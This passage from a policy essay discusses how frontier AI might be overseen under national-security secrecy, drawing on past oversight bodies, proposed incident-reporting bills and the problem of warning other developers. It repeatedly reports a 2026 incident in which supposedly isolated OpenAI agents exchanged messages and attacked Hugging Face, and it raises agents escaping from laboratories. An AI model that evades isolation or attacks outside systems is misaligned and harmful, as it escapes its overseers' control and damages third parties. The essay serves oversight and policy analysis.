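9. **Technical documents and incident reports for the EU.** The Commerce Department could try to stop these with a letter, and a developer would be more afraid of criminal penalties at home than of a fine in Brussels. The public summary of training content would probably last longer than the confidential files, because it contains less technical detail.

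Companies would be more likely to stop publishing detailed accounts of accidents, like the three that appeared on 26 August 2026, than to stop any of these disclosures, because no law requires the accounts.

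## How could oversight continue under secrecy?

Oversight can continue under secrecy if someone independent can see the secret work and tell others enough to act on it. The American government has set up several bodies to do this since 1946. Most got good access, at least for a while, but were less good at warning people outside. The main AI incident-reporting bills in Congress have a similar weakness, because they would get reports to officials within days but do much less to pass the lessons on to other developers.

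### What does each side want to protect?

Officials and companies want to keep valuable or dangerous capabilities away from their rivals, while nearly everyone else wants to know whether the models are safe. These aims conflict more over some types of information than others.

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. In a 2024 RAND report, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues pointed out that a thief who copies the weights gets the finished model for a tiny fraction of its training cost. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued the same year that open weights let researchers study a model without asking its developer for permission. For a model that can break into military networks, this seems a better reason to let outsiders examine the weights under guard than to publish them.

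Deciding which training methods to keep secret is harder. Mark and Scher want to restrict dangerous methods because nobody can take an idea back once a rival has read it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness about capabilities could speed up a race between developers, but that openness about safety measures looked beneficial. However, the same method can improve both safety and capabilities. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which later made chatbots good enough to sell.

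Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argues that publishing the recipe for a virus that could cause a pandemic would let thousands of people with the right laboratory skills make it. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that software companies fix flaws largely because researchers publish them. These arguments are compatible, because a company can often fix its software in weeks and nobody can vaccinate the world that quickly. Researchers therefore need to delay publishing exploits, while some biological details may need to stay secret indefinitely. Experts still disagree about which ones. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked two journals to cut details from papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full.

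In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) favors more disclosure of test results but clearly explains why companies worry about it. A developer might invent an efficient safety test that any competitor could copy from even a basic description. But he warns that a vague description may not show how much risk a model poses, and that outsiders sometimes need "deep access" to databases or even weights to judge that risk.

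The best argument for secrecy about accidents is the Air Force's point that people admit mistakes more readily in confidence. Charles Billings, a NASA doctor, accepted this when he designed a reporting system for American aviation in the 1970s. Pilots report their own errors confidentially, and staff remove the names and share the lessons with everyone in the industry, which protects the pilots without hiding what went wrong.

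The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules themselves. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor who wrote about secret law in 2015, accepted that a rule can occasionally reveal an operation, but he wanted the government to announce whenever it makes a secret rule and to give the rule an expiry date. The Center for American Progress says that under the White House's unpublished framework for frontier models, officials could, for example, let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election, deny it to the Democratic National Committee, and tell nobody.

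### Bodies that have overseen secret programmes

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, with nine members from each chamber. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could send its own bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally can't do. In late 1960, some committee members toured American nuclear weapons sites in Europe and were alarmed to find bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. Their secret report helped persuade President Kennedy to have coded locks fitted to the weapons, without the committee having to make the problem public.

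The committee did much worse on reactor safety, because its members were also keen promoters of nuclear power. In 1957 the commission had published an estimate that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. A revised study in 1965 put the worst case at about 45,000. The commission shelved the study and told the committee's chairman in a short letter that the damage could be greater than the old estimate. The committee did not make the new figure public, and the commission released the documents only in 1973. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

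A better precedent for AI is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee nuclear weapons plants. Private contractors run most of these plants, much as an AI company might run a secret project for the Pentagon. The board has five members, no more than three from one party, and its staff can inspect classified work. It publishes its safety recommendations unless they contain classified information, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject them. It also posts its inspectors' regular reports online, so the public can read about a faulty ventilation system in a building used for secret work.

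The board cannot give orders, and in 2017 its own chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed that the White House abolish it. The following year, an Energy Department order narrowed the board's access to staff, documents and some facilities. Congress rewrote the law in December 2019 to guarantee "prompt and unfettered access". Working in public probably helped to save the board, because local residents and members of Congress knew what they would lose.

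The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995, decides whether agencies have kept documents secret for too long. Although its members come from the agencies that classify most of these documents, it has released at least some extra information in about 70% of the documents it has ruled on. However, it has no power over Restricted Data, and its backlog makes it far too slow to help prevent an accident.

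Inspectors general work inside agencies but also report to Congress. In March 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general published an unclassified report showing that the FBI had misused national security letters, which are secret demands for telephone and financial records. The CIA's inspector general finished a critical review of the agency's interrogation programme in 2004, but the public got no readable version until August 2009, after a lawsuit. Inspectors general are also easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025, and a judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them. Inspectors general mainly oversee their own agencies and those agencies' contracts, so they usually could not examine a private laboratory's own research.

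### The double black box

These overseers could usually understand what they saw once they got access. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that this won't be true of AI. She discusses the problem in Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's *The Double Black Box* (2025), a podcast about her book of the same name. The outer box is the usual secrecy around national security, and a security clearance gets overseers past it. The clearance doesn't help them with the inner box, which is the model, because even its developer may not know why it produced a particular answer.

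In a review of the book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) writes that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a military model, especially if a contractor trained it. Patel also writes that members of Congress may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Access to records isn't enough to explain an incident. OpenAI had its own logs of the attack on Hugging Face, but METR's outside analysis still helped explain why the agents carried it out.

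Deeks wants a Joint Committee on AI and a statute that would make agencies report high-risk uses of AI to Congress, roughly as they report covert operations. Patel thinks this would be an improvement but doubts that the comparison fits. A covert operation is a distinct event, whereas an AI system on a battlefield may run all day, and Congress would have to decide which of the system's decisions agencies should report. This objection is weaker for an accident at a frontier developer, which is usually a distinct event too.

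A joint committee seems unlikely to be formed soon. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who supported one, lost the contest to lead the Senate Democrats on 1 December 2026. Lau and colleagues mention a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a separate AI panel because it would take over part of their work. House members have instead formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. But as an informal group, the caucus can't compel a company to hand over documents.

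Deeks also suggests an expert board with access to classified information, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel calls this kind of independent oversight critical. However, Trump removed that board's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. Members of an AI board would need stronger protection against removal, and the courts may not let Congress provide it.

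Patel is more optimistic about what the government can safely publish. Congress has required officials to review the secret surveillance court's important opinions for release. The published versions have shown how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules, although officials had long treated them as too sensitive to discuss.

### Would another developer hear in time?

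On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The crash led to Billings's reporting system.

The Hugging Face attack offers the same kind of check on proposals about AI. Suppose the government had classified the incident as soon as OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July 2026, and another developer was planning a similar test in early August. That developer would have needed a warning by the end of July.

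Hattingh proposes a public-interest override that would stop a company from redacting a trade secret from its safety framework if readers needed it to understand a catastrophic risk. The state could contest a redaction. This is a good idea for peacetime, but it would not have warned the other developer, because it covers safety frameworks rather than accidents and does not affect national security redactions. The classification order already has an override that lets senior officials release properly classified information in exceptional cases if the public interest outweighs the damage from disclosure, but nobody else can use it or compel officials to do so.

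Hattingh also wants his override soon because, if AI companies get used to unlimited redactions now, courts may make it expensive to remove that right later. In the *Monsanto* case, the Supreme Court held that the government could not publish pesticide data it had promised to keep secret, but could publish data the company had submitted without such a promise. In 2002 an appeals court went further and struck down a state law on disclosing tobacco ingredients, even though nobody had explicitly promised the companies secrecy.

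Besides disclosure and court review, the Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override a government restriction on a model. LawAI, a legal research group, criticises the restrictions on Fable 5 for giving Anthropic no due process and relying on powers Congress did not design for frontier AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would create a formal procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the order would have to describe the circumstances that made the model dangerous. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order.

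This would be much fairer than a letter with a 90-minute deadline, and the expiry dates would stop a temporary wartime order from lasting for decades. But it would not have produced a warning in July, because OpenAI stopped the attack itself and the government issued no order. Expiry dates are also too slow to allow a timely warning, since a 45-day order issued on 20 July would have lapsed on 3 September.

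Outside evaluators could provide some oversight under secrecy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. The evaluator would have to tell the company and the Commerce Department within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier favourable assessment. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their AI research is done without human review.

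An evaluator with several clients could use what it learns from one when testing the others. After seeing OpenAI's agents communicate when they were supposed to be isolated, it could check for the same weakness at its other clients without naming OpenAI. But it would need clearances for classified work, and its contract or the secrecy rules might forbid even an anonymous use of what it learned. It might also be reluctant to upset a client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A panel advising Governor Newsom therefore suggests that state officials, rather than the companies, could assign auditors.

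Incident reports are the most promising route, and a federal office has an important advantage over a state one because its staff can hold the clearances needed to read classified reports. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report by 23 July. The bill also handles secret deployments better than California's contract exception. A developer could postpone its public report on a model supplied under national security restrictions, but only if it gave the report to the department first.

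After receiving an incident report, the department would have to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and would send Congress an anonymised summary once a year from 2028. State attorneys general could ask for copies, but the reporting sections don't require anyone to warn another developer. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, has a similar gap. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would report within seven days, and the department would notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Intelligence agencies and police might also be notified. Newsom's panel wants to cut California's deadline to 48 hours, but that would only get the report to officials sooner.

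Congress may still change these bills. Lori Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would also add disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Another bipartisan group has published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would also require incident reports. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says the act would leave states free to adopt stronger rules. Those state rules could still apply if courts struck down the federal ones. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, the ban on state rules would remain even if judges struck down the bill's transparency rules, so states could not replace them. The commentary also criticises the bill for omitting whistleblower protections.

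Definitions could cause delay too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed the 2022 cyber incident law, the term "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

The most useful addition would be to require the department to send out an unclassified summary by a fixed date. The surveillance law of 2015 is a partial precedent. It requires officials to publish an unclassified summary of any important court opinion they decide they can't release, but it sets no firm deadline, so the public can wait a long time. For AI incidents, Congress could give the department seven days to warn every large developer, and let only the secretary delay a warning, with notice to Congress. Under that rule, developers would have received a warning by July 30, 2026. The department could have told them that supposedly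 isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages and had attacked a real company, and explained what to check, without mentioning OpenAI or the classified test.

In a war, a warning sent to every large developer would probably reach China before long. Chinese officials would learn that an American laboratory had lost control of its agents, and Chinese developers might fix the same fault in their own tests. Some American officials would see this as a reason to withhold the warning. But an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could attack American companies too, so the United States would also gain something by helping China prevent an escape.
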